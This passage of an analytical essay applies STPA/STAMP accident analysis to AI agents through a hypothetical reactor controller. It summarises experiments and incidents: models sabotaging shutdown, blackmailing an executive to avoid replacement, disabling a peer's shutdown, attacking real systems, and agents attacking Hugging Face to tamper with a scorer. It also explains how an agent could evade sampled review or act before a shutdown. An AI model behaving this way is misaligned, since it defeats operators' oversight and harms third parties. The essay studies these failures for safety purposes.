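A longer record of their behaviour wouldn't help tell them apart. If the true chance is *c*, agent A computes (c/10) × 1,000 and agent B computes c × 100. Both equal 100c, so both agents vent only when the true chance is above 0.1. The agent their designers wanted would vent whenever it is above 0.01.

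A much simpler controller could do the same thing by following a rule that opens the vent at the pressure where the true chance of a rupture reaches 0.1. It would not need to estimate that chance or consider how bad a rupture would be. When the true chance is between 0.01 and 0.1, all three controllers leave the vent shut when it should be open. Outside that range they all do what the designers wanted, so an engineer couldn't tell from the plant's logs which of the three she has. Agent A has a flawed process model and needs a better estimate, the rule is an inadequate control algorithm and needs a different threshold, and Agent B needs a different objective.

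### Trading probability for value

The example works because expected value multiplies a probability by a value, and only the product affects the choice. The same trade is available for any number of states and actions. Start with an agent that ranks its actions by expected value, with probabilities P(s) and values U(a, s) as before. Then pick any positive number k(s) for each state of the world, and define a second agent with these probabilities and values:

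Q(s) = k(s) × P(s) / K

V(a, s) = U(a, s) / k(s)

K is the sum of k(s) × P(s) over all the states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The k(s) cancel, so

Σ Q(s) × V(a, s) = (1/K) × Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

For every action, one agent's expected value is the other's divided by the same positive number, so the two agents rank all possible actions identically. Their probabilities can differ by any amount, as long as neither agent treats as impossible something the other thinks possible.

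The second agent's values are unusual in that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to it in different states of the world. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, and it isn't always strange. The same sum of money may well be worth more to someone if she falls ill than if she stays healthy.

Agents A and B are not quite a perfect pair, so an engineer could tell them apart with a bet. Suppose that engineers can examine the metal afterwards to find out whether the vessel was weak, meaning that it would have ruptured that night with the vent shut. She offers each agent a prize worth 100 if the vessel was weak, at a price of 2. Agent A values the bet at 0.005 × 100, or 0.5, and declines. Agent B values it at 0.05 × 100, or 5, and accepts.

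But the formula also allows an agent that has A's false belief and still accepts the bet. This agent thinks the chance is 0.005 and values everything that happens in a weak vessel ten times as highly as B does. To it, the prize is worth 1,000 if the vessel is weak, so the bet is worth 0.005 × 1,000, or 5. It will make the same choice as B on every bet the engineer can devise. She can rule it out only by assuming that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether the vessel is weak or not.

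Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, examine how far this assumption can be relaxed. They trace a related puzzle in decision theory to two equivalent descriptions of an agent that treat different things as constant. They also prove that a unique state-dependent utility can be recovered without any prize of constant value, using hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world.

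For a rough equivalent with the reactor, engineers could let a random draw with known odds decide whether a simulated vessel is weak, and tell the agent the odds. If the agent accepts odds of 0.05, its own estimate no longer matters. Agent A would vent, and so would the agent with A's belief and the odd values, but agent B would still compute 5 and leave the vent shut.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that there can be a fact about which of two descriptions of an agent is correct even when both predict the same choices, because descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. An engineer has a more practical reason to find out whether agent A or agent B runs the plant, which is that they respond differently to a better estimate of the danger.

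### Planners and rewards

Agents A and B at least both calculate sensibly. If an analyst doesn't know that, the problem gets considerably worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. Their concern was machines that learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so such a machine has to work out two things from behaviour at once, a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included). Written as a formula, the planner *p* takes the reward *R* and returns the policy π:

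p(R) = π

Knowing π perfectly doesn't determine R. For any policy and any reward at all, some planner connects them, namely the one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume an observer who already knows the complete policy and the environment, and who has nothing left to learn by watching. The proof uses nothing peculiar to people, so it applies to the reactor agent as well. All of these descriptions fit an agent that vents only above 0.1:

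- It wants nothing, and its planner is a fixed habit.
- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- It wants the opposite of what it does at each moment, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible pairs of planner and reward over the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the agent has to contain enough information to generate its policy. Given the policy, a few short operations are enough to build each of the silly pairs, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing a pair also adds little length. If an agent wants output and plans well, the reversed description has it hating output and planning perversely, which takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

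The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could rig a language to make any chosen description short. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which those few operations are easy to write. They also conjecture that a sensible description of a human is longer than the silly ones. In support, they point out that a sensible description has to specify how strong each bias is, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

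Armstrong and Mindermann think preferences can still be inferred. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, and take this to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. An analyst needs such assumptions too. For an AI system, a useful one is that new information about the plant changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective. If that is true, the analyst can give the agent information and see whether its behaviour changes.

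### What an engineer can change

The comparison of tests also needs Agent C, which resembles the assistance agent that misjudged its operators' wishes. Its estimate of the chance of a rupture is correct, but it wrongly believes that its operators count a rupture as a loss of 100, so it also computes 5.

The table shows how each controller responds to a change, starting from a true chance of 0.05. The numbers in brackets are the expected cost the agent computes for leaving the vent shut, which it compares with 10 for venting.

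| Change | Agent A (wrong about the reactor) | Agent C (wrong about the operators) | Agent B (different objective) | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct the estimated chance | Vents (50) | Stays shut (5) | Stays shut (5) | Stays shut |
| Operators explain that a rupture costs them 1,000 | Stays shut (5) | Vents (50) | Stays shut (5) | Stays shut |
| A rupture becomes three times as harmful | Vents (15) | Vents (15) | Vents (15) | Stays shut |
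| A rupture would also destroy product worth 400 | Stays shut (7) | Vents (25) | Vents (25) | Stays shut |
| Engineers ask for the chance of a rupture | Answers 0.005 | Answers 0.05 | Answers 0.05, if honest | Has no answer |

Each result assumes that the agent believes what engineers tell it, and that B discounts harm to people but counts lost product in full. No single test separates all four, and each test can give a misleading result.

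Correcting the feedback is the standard STPA repair for a flawed process model, so a plant would probably try it first. If the agent then starts venting, a false belief was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the analyst can't yet conclude that it is agent B, because it may still hold the false belief. For example, it may misread the replacement gauge as it misread the original.

An agent can have a wrong objective even if it opens the vent once its belief is corrected. Suppose an agent believes the chance of a rupture is 0.02 when it is 0.05, and gives a rupture a weight of 250. It computes 5, like the others. With the right estimate it computes 12.5 and vents, and the engineers conclude that they have fixed the problem. But it will now vent only when the true chance is above 0.04, four times the level its designers intended.

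Clarifying the instruction identifies an agent like C, provided that nothing else about the agent responds to instructions. But a real system may follow explicit commands because training rewarded that, whatever else it pursues. Such an agent would open the vent when told to but might still skip an inspection that nobody mentioned. To find out whether it would, engineers need to vary the situation while keeping the instruction the same.

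Asking the agent for predictions takes little effort, and at the plant it would immediately reveal agent A's false belief. But agent B has a reason to answer 0.005, since engineers would then try to correct an estimate that was never wrong. Scoring B's answers for accuracy helps only if B cares about the score. Even an honest answer may come from a different part of the system than the one that decides about the vent.

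Changing the stakes separates agents that weigh consequences from rules that don't. When a rupture becomes three times as harmful, all three agents vent and the rule doesn't change its behaviour. The test doesn't distinguish A from B unless the engineer changes what kind of thing is at stake. To do that, she has to guess what B values, and the test is uninformative if she guesses wrong. Raising the stakes at a chemical plant is also hard without either creating a real danger or staging one that the agent might recognise as fake.

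Investigators can inspect the agent's internals without asking it anything. If a probe finds that the network estimates the chance at 0.05 while the agent acts as if it were 0.005, a different objective becomes much more likely. However, in maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues found maps inside a model, but editing those maps did not reliably steer it. Auditors have also often missed objectives that researchers planted.

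A more general difficulty with tests that change something and watch the result is that the investigator may not know what the change altered. A sentence that corrects a model's belief, for example, may also hint at what the user would like it to do. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation into the motives behind language models' misbehaviour, warns of this problem, though it found careful changes to the prompt or the environment by far its most effective way to check a hypothesis. It recommends combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. An analyst choosing only between "false belief" and "hidden agenda" would also miss some motives. In one of the paper's cases, DeepSeek's R1 model deceived a user to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it.

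### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran almost exactly this kind of test on a real model. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and some readers saw signs of a survival drive. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated whether the models simply didn't know which of two instructions took priority.

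The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, which it requested one at a time and had to answer at the end. On its third request, it received a notice that the next one would shut its machine down. Obeying meant never submitting the answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it went straight on to make the next request, so merely looking around first counted as failure. Each version of the test ran 1,000 times:

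| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

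The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

These results fit agent C much better than agent B. A model with a strong preference for its own survival should have resisted most when threatened with replacement, but Gemini didn't resist at all. Its written reasoning also supports this reading. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini did not comply at first, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures remaining after the warning, the share was 89%. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. A player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the puzzle is to get round the announcement.

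A critic in the same discussion objected that testing the model with clear instructions doesn't show why it resisted without them. On his reading, the model reasons that staying on is useful for nearly any task, but an explicit order outweighs that reason. If so, engineers can remove each bad behaviour by forbidding it explicitly, while the reasoning that produced it continues in other situations. He expected the clarified prompt to stop the model from resisting shutdown, but not from doing other things its users would dislike.

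The reply distinguished two kinds of self-preservation. A model may avoid shutdown because shutting down would interrupt its current task, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. The first is enough to explain the results. The critic did not think the distinction mattered much, since a model that concludes in every task that shutdown would hinder the task will be about as dangerous as one with the general tendency. His opponent thought it mattered a great deal, because developers who can set a model's goals in each conversation can also set limits that take priority over those goals.

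The distinction does matter to an analyst using STPA. If a model resists only when its orders conflict, better instructions can repair its process model. The experiment shows that this happened here, at least most of the time, but it can't rule out other causes. Google DeepMind allows that the model may also have a mild preference for self-preservation that clear instructions override, which would make it much like the agent with a weight of 250.

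In other experiments, more resistance remained after the instructions were clarified. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's follow-up, tested increasingly firm instructions, ending with one that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance in xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting, and that the researchers held that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation".

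Part of the disagreement comes from how the prompts were worded. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. A larger Palisade study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered more than 100,000 trials and thirteen models, including GPT-5, and again found that behaviour depended on how clear and strong the instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That is odd if the models were only unsure whose wishes came first, because developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

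If small changes in wording have such large effects, a weak preference will be hard to detect in this setting. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* argues more generally that when a test contains conflicting directives or nudges, investigators tend to discover those instead of the model's motives. An engineer testing the reactor agent should therefore remove conflicts between the agent's production target and its safety instructions before drawing conclusions about its objective.

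### When the model says the scenario is real

Another experiment from 2025 was designed to create conflict. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulated companies in which a language model managing email discovered that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The designers removed the honest ways of preventing the replacement, so blackmail was nearly the only option left. In the main version, the model had also been assigned the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning.

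Most of the 16 models blackmailed the executive. In 100 runs per model, the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, 15% for GPT-4o and about zero for Llama 4 Maverick. In some models, either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour. The researchers saw no harmful behaviour when neither was present.

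The models seem to resemble agent B, because they acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were considering was unethical, and then did it. Clarifying the instruction also worked less well than in the maths test, since models often disobeyed direct commands not to behave in these ways. Still, a model might have done all this because it believed the scenario was fictional. In that case, it had a false belief about the situation and thought it was harming nobody.

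Anthropic examined this by telling Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. If the misbehaviour came from treating the scenario as fiction, the reverse should have happened.

That counts against the innocent explanation, but less than it might seem. The researchers sorted the runs by what Claude said rather than assigning the belief at random. In some runs, Claude might have reasoned more carefully and so both spotted the artificial setting and avoided blackmail, without one causing the other. What Claude said may also differ from what guided its action. If it did behave better because it thought it was being watched, tests in general make it look safer than it is, including any test an engineer might use to classify it.

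The version with no conflict over goals is even harder to classify. The replacement model had the same goals as the old one and was better, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* cited this result against the explanation that the instructions were unclear, and quoted Anthropic's account of the models' reasoning. Some models inferred that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Some distrusted the claim that the new system shared their goals. Others stated directly that self-preservation was critical. The first two are false or unsupported beliefs, and the third looks like an objective. Anthropic suspected a combination but could not say how much each contributed.

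The models in these experiments are now old, and work on newer ones has not settled the matter either. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two studies with contrasting results. In one, a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompt did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. In the other, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer with which it had a good history. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that nothing in those prompts stressed goals or tasks.

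Deleting the prompt's emphasis on goals might work by correcting a false belief, if the model had read "achieve your goal" as meaning that the operators would accept any consequences. It might instead work by removing an objective that the prompt had supplied, in which case the prompt would count as an unsafe control input under STPA. Neither explanation covers a model that protects a peer without any such prompt, although that model might still have wrongly believed that its users would want the peer kept running. An analyst cannot determine from the published rate whether the model held that belief.

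### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had attacked real organisations' systems. The prompt had wrongly told the models that everything around them was simulated, so each began with a false belief. All of them were pursuing their assigned task, which was to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company.

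What makes the incidents useful here is that evidence of the truth appeared partway through, as if somebody had corrected the feedback. The three models involved responded differently:

- An internal research model came to the conclusion that its target was real, and stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and never reconsidered.
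- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued in all four.

The research model behaved as agent A does when engineers correct its estimate. Mythos 5 fits the STPA category of a controller that receives correct feedback and misinterprets it. Mythos 5 remarked that the plan would be wrong in reality, which is some evidence that its objective was not the problem. However, a model with a strong interest in finishing the task might also be too easily persuaded that the task was harmless. Anthropic considers how far Mythos 5 went to be less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

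Opus 4.7 is the difficult case because it knew the fact that made its actions harmful, which was that the company was real. It may still have been wrong about what the testers wanted. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which makes it resemble agent C. Anthropic's overall analysis gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised that the company was real and continued, but its description of the incident reports that reasoning only in those two. For the other two, an analyst can't rule out that the model gave too little weight to harming a real company.

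Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for most of the runs, but Anthropic is judging its own models, and it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have made a difference. Running the same situations with such a prompt, in an environment that really was closed, would directly test whether Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its testers.

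The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face involved a different sort of false belief. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated what the agents were trying to do, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated. About 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to their particular tasks, or shared resources. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

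If somebody had corrected the agents' belief about the scorer, the most common reason for joining the attack would have disappeared, and perhaps most of the attack too. An analyst could therefore correctly record a flawed process model. But the belief mattered to the agents only because they wanted to pass without solving the tasks, while the people who set the test wanted to know whether they could solve them. An agent with an accurate picture of the scorer would still have wanted to pass without solving the tasks, but would not have needed to go to Hugging Face to do it.

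## Blame, intent and controllers that act on purpose

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so deliberately, and investigators read their reasoning to find out what they were trying to achieve. Someone trained in STAMP might be uneasy about that, because Leveson wants investigators to stop asking who is to blame, and asking about an agent's goals can sound like the start of an accusation. If her argument against blame also rules out questions about objectives, STAMP is of little use for analyzing a misaligned AI.

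### The case against blame

Leveson wants safety engineers to stop assuming that they must assign blame to learn from accidents. Her replacement assumption begins, "Blame is the enemy of safety." She argues that blame belongs to law and morality. A court picks out one cause from many because it has to decide who pays damages, but engineers usually have no objective way to do that and no need to.

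Leveson's main complaint is that blame ends investigations too early, because an investigator working backwards through the events tends to stop at the first person who seems to deserve it. One example she gave in 2004 was the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, where a maintenance worker left out a part called a slip disk while washing pipes. By then the plant's owners had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. She thinks that if the worker had fitted the disk, something else would have set off the accident.

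In studies that Leveson cites, people high in an organisation tended to blame workers, while those lower down tended to blame the organisation. Investigators mostly attributed near misses to technical faults, but more often blamed operators when similar events caused losses. Blame also makes witnesses less willing to talk.

Leveson wants investigators to ask why it made sense for people to act as they did under the conditions they faced. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error*, gives similar advice and treats human error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by that letter, but the computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson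 gives seven explanations for the turn, each complete in itself, and "pilot error" is one of them. Asking why typing R made sense would lead an investigator to the chart.

The pilots at Cali and their airline wanted the plane to land safely. Leveson writes that "most people are not malicious" and that they do their best with the information they have. If engineers understand why those efforts fell short, they can change the system so that sincere efforts succeed. By writing "most", Leveson allows that some people mean harm, but in her book's section on blame she makes no exception for sabotage and gives no advice about such people. Engineers have since developed versions of STPA for security that consider attackers.

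Asking why an action made sense to the controller still works when the controller has a different objective. Keeping the vent shut made sense to the reactor agent because it would give up only a little product to prevent a breach. The usual remedy of helping the controller succeed would make things worse here, because the agent was not sincerely trying to keep the plant safe.

### Blame, intent and objective

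Blame, intent and objectives are easy to confuse. Blame is a moral or legal judgement that somebody deserves censure. Intent is a state of mind, namely what a person means to do or bring about. An objective, as before, is what a controller actually pursues. For example, a thermostat has an objective but no intent, and people don't blame it when a room is cold.

Leveson uses an example to distinguish a person's goal, meaning the end state they want, from their motive, meaning the reason they want it, and from their intent. Somebody drives too fast in a snowstorm and slides into a telephone pole. The driver's goal was to get home quickly, and the motive was that guests were coming and dinner wasn't ready. The driver intended to go fast but not to hit the pole. An investigator could record all of this without deciding whether the driver deserves blame.

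So rejecting blame would commit STAMP to leaving out objectives only if her complaints about blame applied to objectives as well. Most of them don't:

- Blame is not an engineering concept, but a goal is, since she makes having one a condition for control.
- Engineers have no objective way to single out one cause as the culprit, but an analyst can record an objective without ranking it above the other causes.
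- Naming an objective can end an investigation too early, but so can naming a false belief.
- Witnesses may become less open. This complaint has some force, because a pilot who hears questions about her goals may suspect that the investigators doubt her good faith.

The last complaint is a reason to ask about motives tactfully. Leveson herself says that a good accident model must examine the goals and motives that might lie behind people's behaviour. In 2004 she went further, arguing that nobody can fully understand accidents without understanding the purposes and decision criteria that guide how people build and run systems.

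She does have a separate worry about evidence, which is that an investigator can't observe a goal or a motive. An operator may sweep the floor because it is dirty, because the supervisor is watching, or because the machine has broken and there is nothing else to do. The operator may not know the reason, or may feel pressure to give a different one afterwards. But beliefs are just as hard to observe, so an investigator who refuses to infer objectives for that reason should, to be consistent, also refuse to infer process models.

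Intent is a harder case, because moral judgements often depend on it and nobody knows whether an AI system has states of mind. But to prevent accidents, engineers need to know whether harm is a controller's aim or only a side effect that it accepts. The reactor agent predicts that the vessel may rupture and accepts the risk for the sake of output, whereas a saboteur would leave the vent shut in order to cause the rupture. If the engineers moved the control room further from the reactor, the agent would carry on as before, with fewer people in danger, but a saboteur who wanted to hurt the operators would look for another way to reach them. Engineers can learn which kind of controller they have from its objective, without deciding whether it has a mind or deserves punishment.

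### Germanwings flight 9525

About half an hour after an Airbus A320 took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot, alone, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. He did not answer air traffic controllers or the people trying to get in, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The fullest account is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by BEA, France's civil aviation investigators.

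The BEA states at the front of its report that it does not apportion blame, but it attributes the crash to a deliberate and planned action by the co-pilot, who had decided to take his own life. When the cockpit recording pointed to an unlawful act, the investigators had to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities but chose to continue their own inquiry. The investigators could name his intent as a cause because the judicial authorities were responsible for judging it.

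In STAMP's terms, the co-pilot was a controller whose control loop worked. The investigators found no fault in the aircraft that could have contributed to the crash, and it did what he told it to. His process model of the aircraft also appears to have been accurate, and he may have rehearsed the action on the outbound flight that morning. However, the BEA concluded that he had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and had probably lost some of his connection with reality. It mentions this to explain why he did not report his illness, but it may also mean that he had false beliefs about his own life and future, which no cockpit instrument could have corrected.

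An analyst who moved up the control structure would find an ordinary flawed process model at the airline and the authorities, which never received the feedback they needed. The system relied on pilots to report their own loss of fitness. The co-pilot had suffered a depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. From December 2014 he saw several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them told the aviation authorities, and some of their sick notes never reached the airline. He flew on 35 days in the three months before the crash.

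The reasons it never arrived are ordinary too. Under German law, a doctor who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison, and there was only general guidance on when danger to the public justified a breach. The co-pilot probably feared losing his career. If he lost his licence, his insurance would have paid him about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, but would not have replaced his income. The BEA compares this with the French nuclear industry, where the employer offers workers who become unfit another job at the same salary.

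The cockpit door is a different sort of cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that could withstand an intruder, but did not fully consider a threat from inside the cockpit. In 2015 the door worked as designed and kept the captain out.

None of this explains why the co-pilot wanted to die, or why he chose to do it with 149 other people on board. *The Rogue Pilot Phenomenon* (Anthony, 2016) observes that investigating a deliberate crash means looking into crew members' private lives, which most accident investigations leave alone. STAMP can go some way in that direction. Braden Brower's MIT master's thesis on suicides and other destructive behaviour in naval shipyards uses CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Brower studied the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS *George Washington*, looking for flaws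 in how the Navy controlled conditions that raise the risk of suicide, such as heavy workloads and poor quality of life. He treats a person's state of mind as something that an organisation influences and ought to monitor, much as the reactor's operators ought to monitor what their agent values.

*System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP) of medical pilot knock-out events* (Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton, 2018) extended STPA to pilots' behaviour after a pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner. It found that existing rules and procedures deal very well with pilots who become medically incapacitated, but preventing deliberate crashes depends on medical decisions about who may fly and on support programmes. The design of the cockpit door still involves trade-offs, as does weighing privacy against public safety.

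Schmid and colleagues classify the deliberate crash as a special subtype of pilot incapacitation. This seems an awkward fit, since an incapacitated pilot is a controller that has stopped working, and the Germanwings co-pilot was working towards a different end. The BEA explains why the difference matters. Under what they call the 1% rule, aviation authorities accept some risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. If the second pilot saves the flight in 99 cases out of 100, only one incapacitation in a hundred ends in an accident. A second pilot offers much less protection against a colleague who is trying to crash, so the original risk might have to be about a hundred times smaller to keep the accident rate the same. The BEA proposes a target of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to crash deliberately, though it admits that this may be difficult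 to reach.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to an AI agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied the people and procedures around a coding agent that works inside the company that developed it. They had no access to any company's internal records, so they modelled a generic developer from published safety policies, technical reports and laws. They assumed that this developer already had reasonable safeguards, including restricted execution environments, automated monitoring and human review of code.

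One of the three methods Carlucci and colleagues applied, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), checks whether a plan for who controls what is complete. It showed that the published policies describe several control actions, such as pausing or restricting a model when the developer loses confidence in it, without saying who carries them out. The policies do name an executive who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to cut deployment back. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have filled these gaps internally without saying so publicly.

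FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways ordinary variation can combine to cause a loss even though nothing has failed. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently. And when a company replaces the model behind the agent, the company's monitoring may still be calibrated to the old model.

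The third method was STPA, with a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. One unsafe control action was the safety team shutting the agent down too late, perhaps because the approval procedure was slow or a warning was stuck in a queue. In the monitoring arrangements developers have described, a human looks at a suspicious session about half an hour after it ends.

The agent's objectives hardly enter the loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues generated with the help of a language model. They condensed about 250 scenarios into 35 types. In one type, though, the agent's learned policy ranks finishing its task, or starting quickly, above obeying a stop signal or waiting for complete information. This is similar to how the reactor agent ranks output above the limit.

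The unsafe control action that sounds most like sabotage is the agent writing code with vulnerabilities or backdoors. The list gives only one type of scenario for it, in which a controller has come to trust the controlled process too much and no longer checks its output. That controller is the engineer who approves the code, so the scenario explains how a backdoor got into the codebase but not why the agent wrote it.

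Another type would have explained more. It covers a controller that knows the safe action but doesn't take it, because acting would go against its own or its organisation's interests. This is nearly the reactor agent's situation, but the language model and the researchers who checked its work applied the type only to unsafe actions by the human controllers. The researchers may have lost some detail when they condensed the scenarios, and they describe the list as a set of candidates. They also intended their work to complement research on misalignment inside the model, so they may have thought that other people had covered the agent's objectives.

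Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of FRAM. The method assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and an agent that strategically adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Leveson makes much the same assumption, that most people are not malicious.

### Whether the controls depend on what the AI wants

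A defender of the study could reply that good controls around an agent make its objectives unimportant. Leveson approves of the injury researcher William Haddon's principle that people should choose countermeasures by how much they will reduce future losses rather than by how important each cause was. Haddon would concentrate on the factors that are easiest to change and whose change would prevent large classes of accident. By that test, an objective inside a trained network is a poor target because it is hard to change. The Germanwings recommendations fit the principle, since better insurance and clearer rules for doctors would help with any pilot who hides a serious illness, whatever he plans to do.

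The defender could add that designers can assume a worst-case controller. This would be a small step for STPA, which has analysts assume a worst-case environment. AI developers already test their monitoring by telling an agent to sabotage a piece of code and checking whether the monitors detect it. The test is informative whether or not the deployed agent would ever want to sabotage code.

A control that guards against one danger can make another worse. A strong cockpit door protects passengers from an intruder but, as Germanwings showed, it can also stop the crew from reaching a pilot who means to crash. The BEA considered several new designs that would let crew members open the door from outside, but recommended none of them because it judged attacks in flight the greater threat. The reactor's designers might face the same choice if they let the agent lock the manual controls to stop a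 panicking operator from doing something dangerous. That makes the reactor safer if the agent values the pressure limit as they do, and more dangerous if it doesn't. The same lock can't suit both cases, so they have to judge which is more likely.

Treating every controller as suspect also has drawbacks. Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric evaluation of all pilots, partly because it would ground healthy pilots for long periods.

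Other controls weaken or fail only when the agent works against them. Suppose reviewers check one session in ten, chosen at random, and always recognise a dangerous change in a session they check. If a careless agent makes such a change in 20 sessions, the reviewers have an 88% chance of catching at least one. An agent that wants to plant a backdoor may need only one session, which gives them a 10% chance of catching it. If the agent can tell which sessions they will check, it can act in one they won't, and their chance is zero.

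The defender is right about controls that limit what an agent can physically do, such as a relief valve it can't reach. For other controls, engineers don't need to know the agent's exact objective, but they do need to know whether it would use a control against them. Two scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues list show why. In one, somebody stops the agent partway through a multi-step change and leaves the system corrupted, which is a reason to warn the agent and let it finish. In the other, the agent detects the shutdown signal and acts quickly before the shutdown takes effect, which is a reason to give no warning.

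## One objective behind several flaws in the control loop

An agent that acts quickly before a shutdown takes effect is responding to the safeguard itself. A blocked sensor line stays blocked whether or not engineers fit a second gauge, but an agent that pursues output may behave differently because the gauge is there. STPA takes one unsafe control action at a time and looks for its causes in each part of the control loop. That works well for a blocked line, which is in one place, but an objective can affect every part of the loop that the agent can reach.

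### Four places where a problem can start

Thomas divides loss scenarios into four classes, according to where in the loop the problem lies. For the agent that does not open the vent when the pressure is above the limit, they are:

| Class | Location of the problem | What happens at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller | The feedback shows high pressure, but the agent doesn't send the command |
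| 2 | The feedback | The pressure is high, but the feedback doesn't show it |
| 3 | The control path | The agent sends the command, but the vent doesn't receive it |
| 4 | The controlled process | The vent receives the command, but doesn't open |

In the last two rows the agent does what it should. Thomas constructs these scenarios by assuming the unsafe control action did not happen and asking what else could lead to the same result. Four types of unsafe control action and four classes give an analyst sixteen patterns to fill in. The analyst starts with broad descriptions, looks for a design change that deals with each, and goes into detail only where she hasn't found one. Thomas reports that this reduces repetition, though the method has more rules and takes longer to teach.

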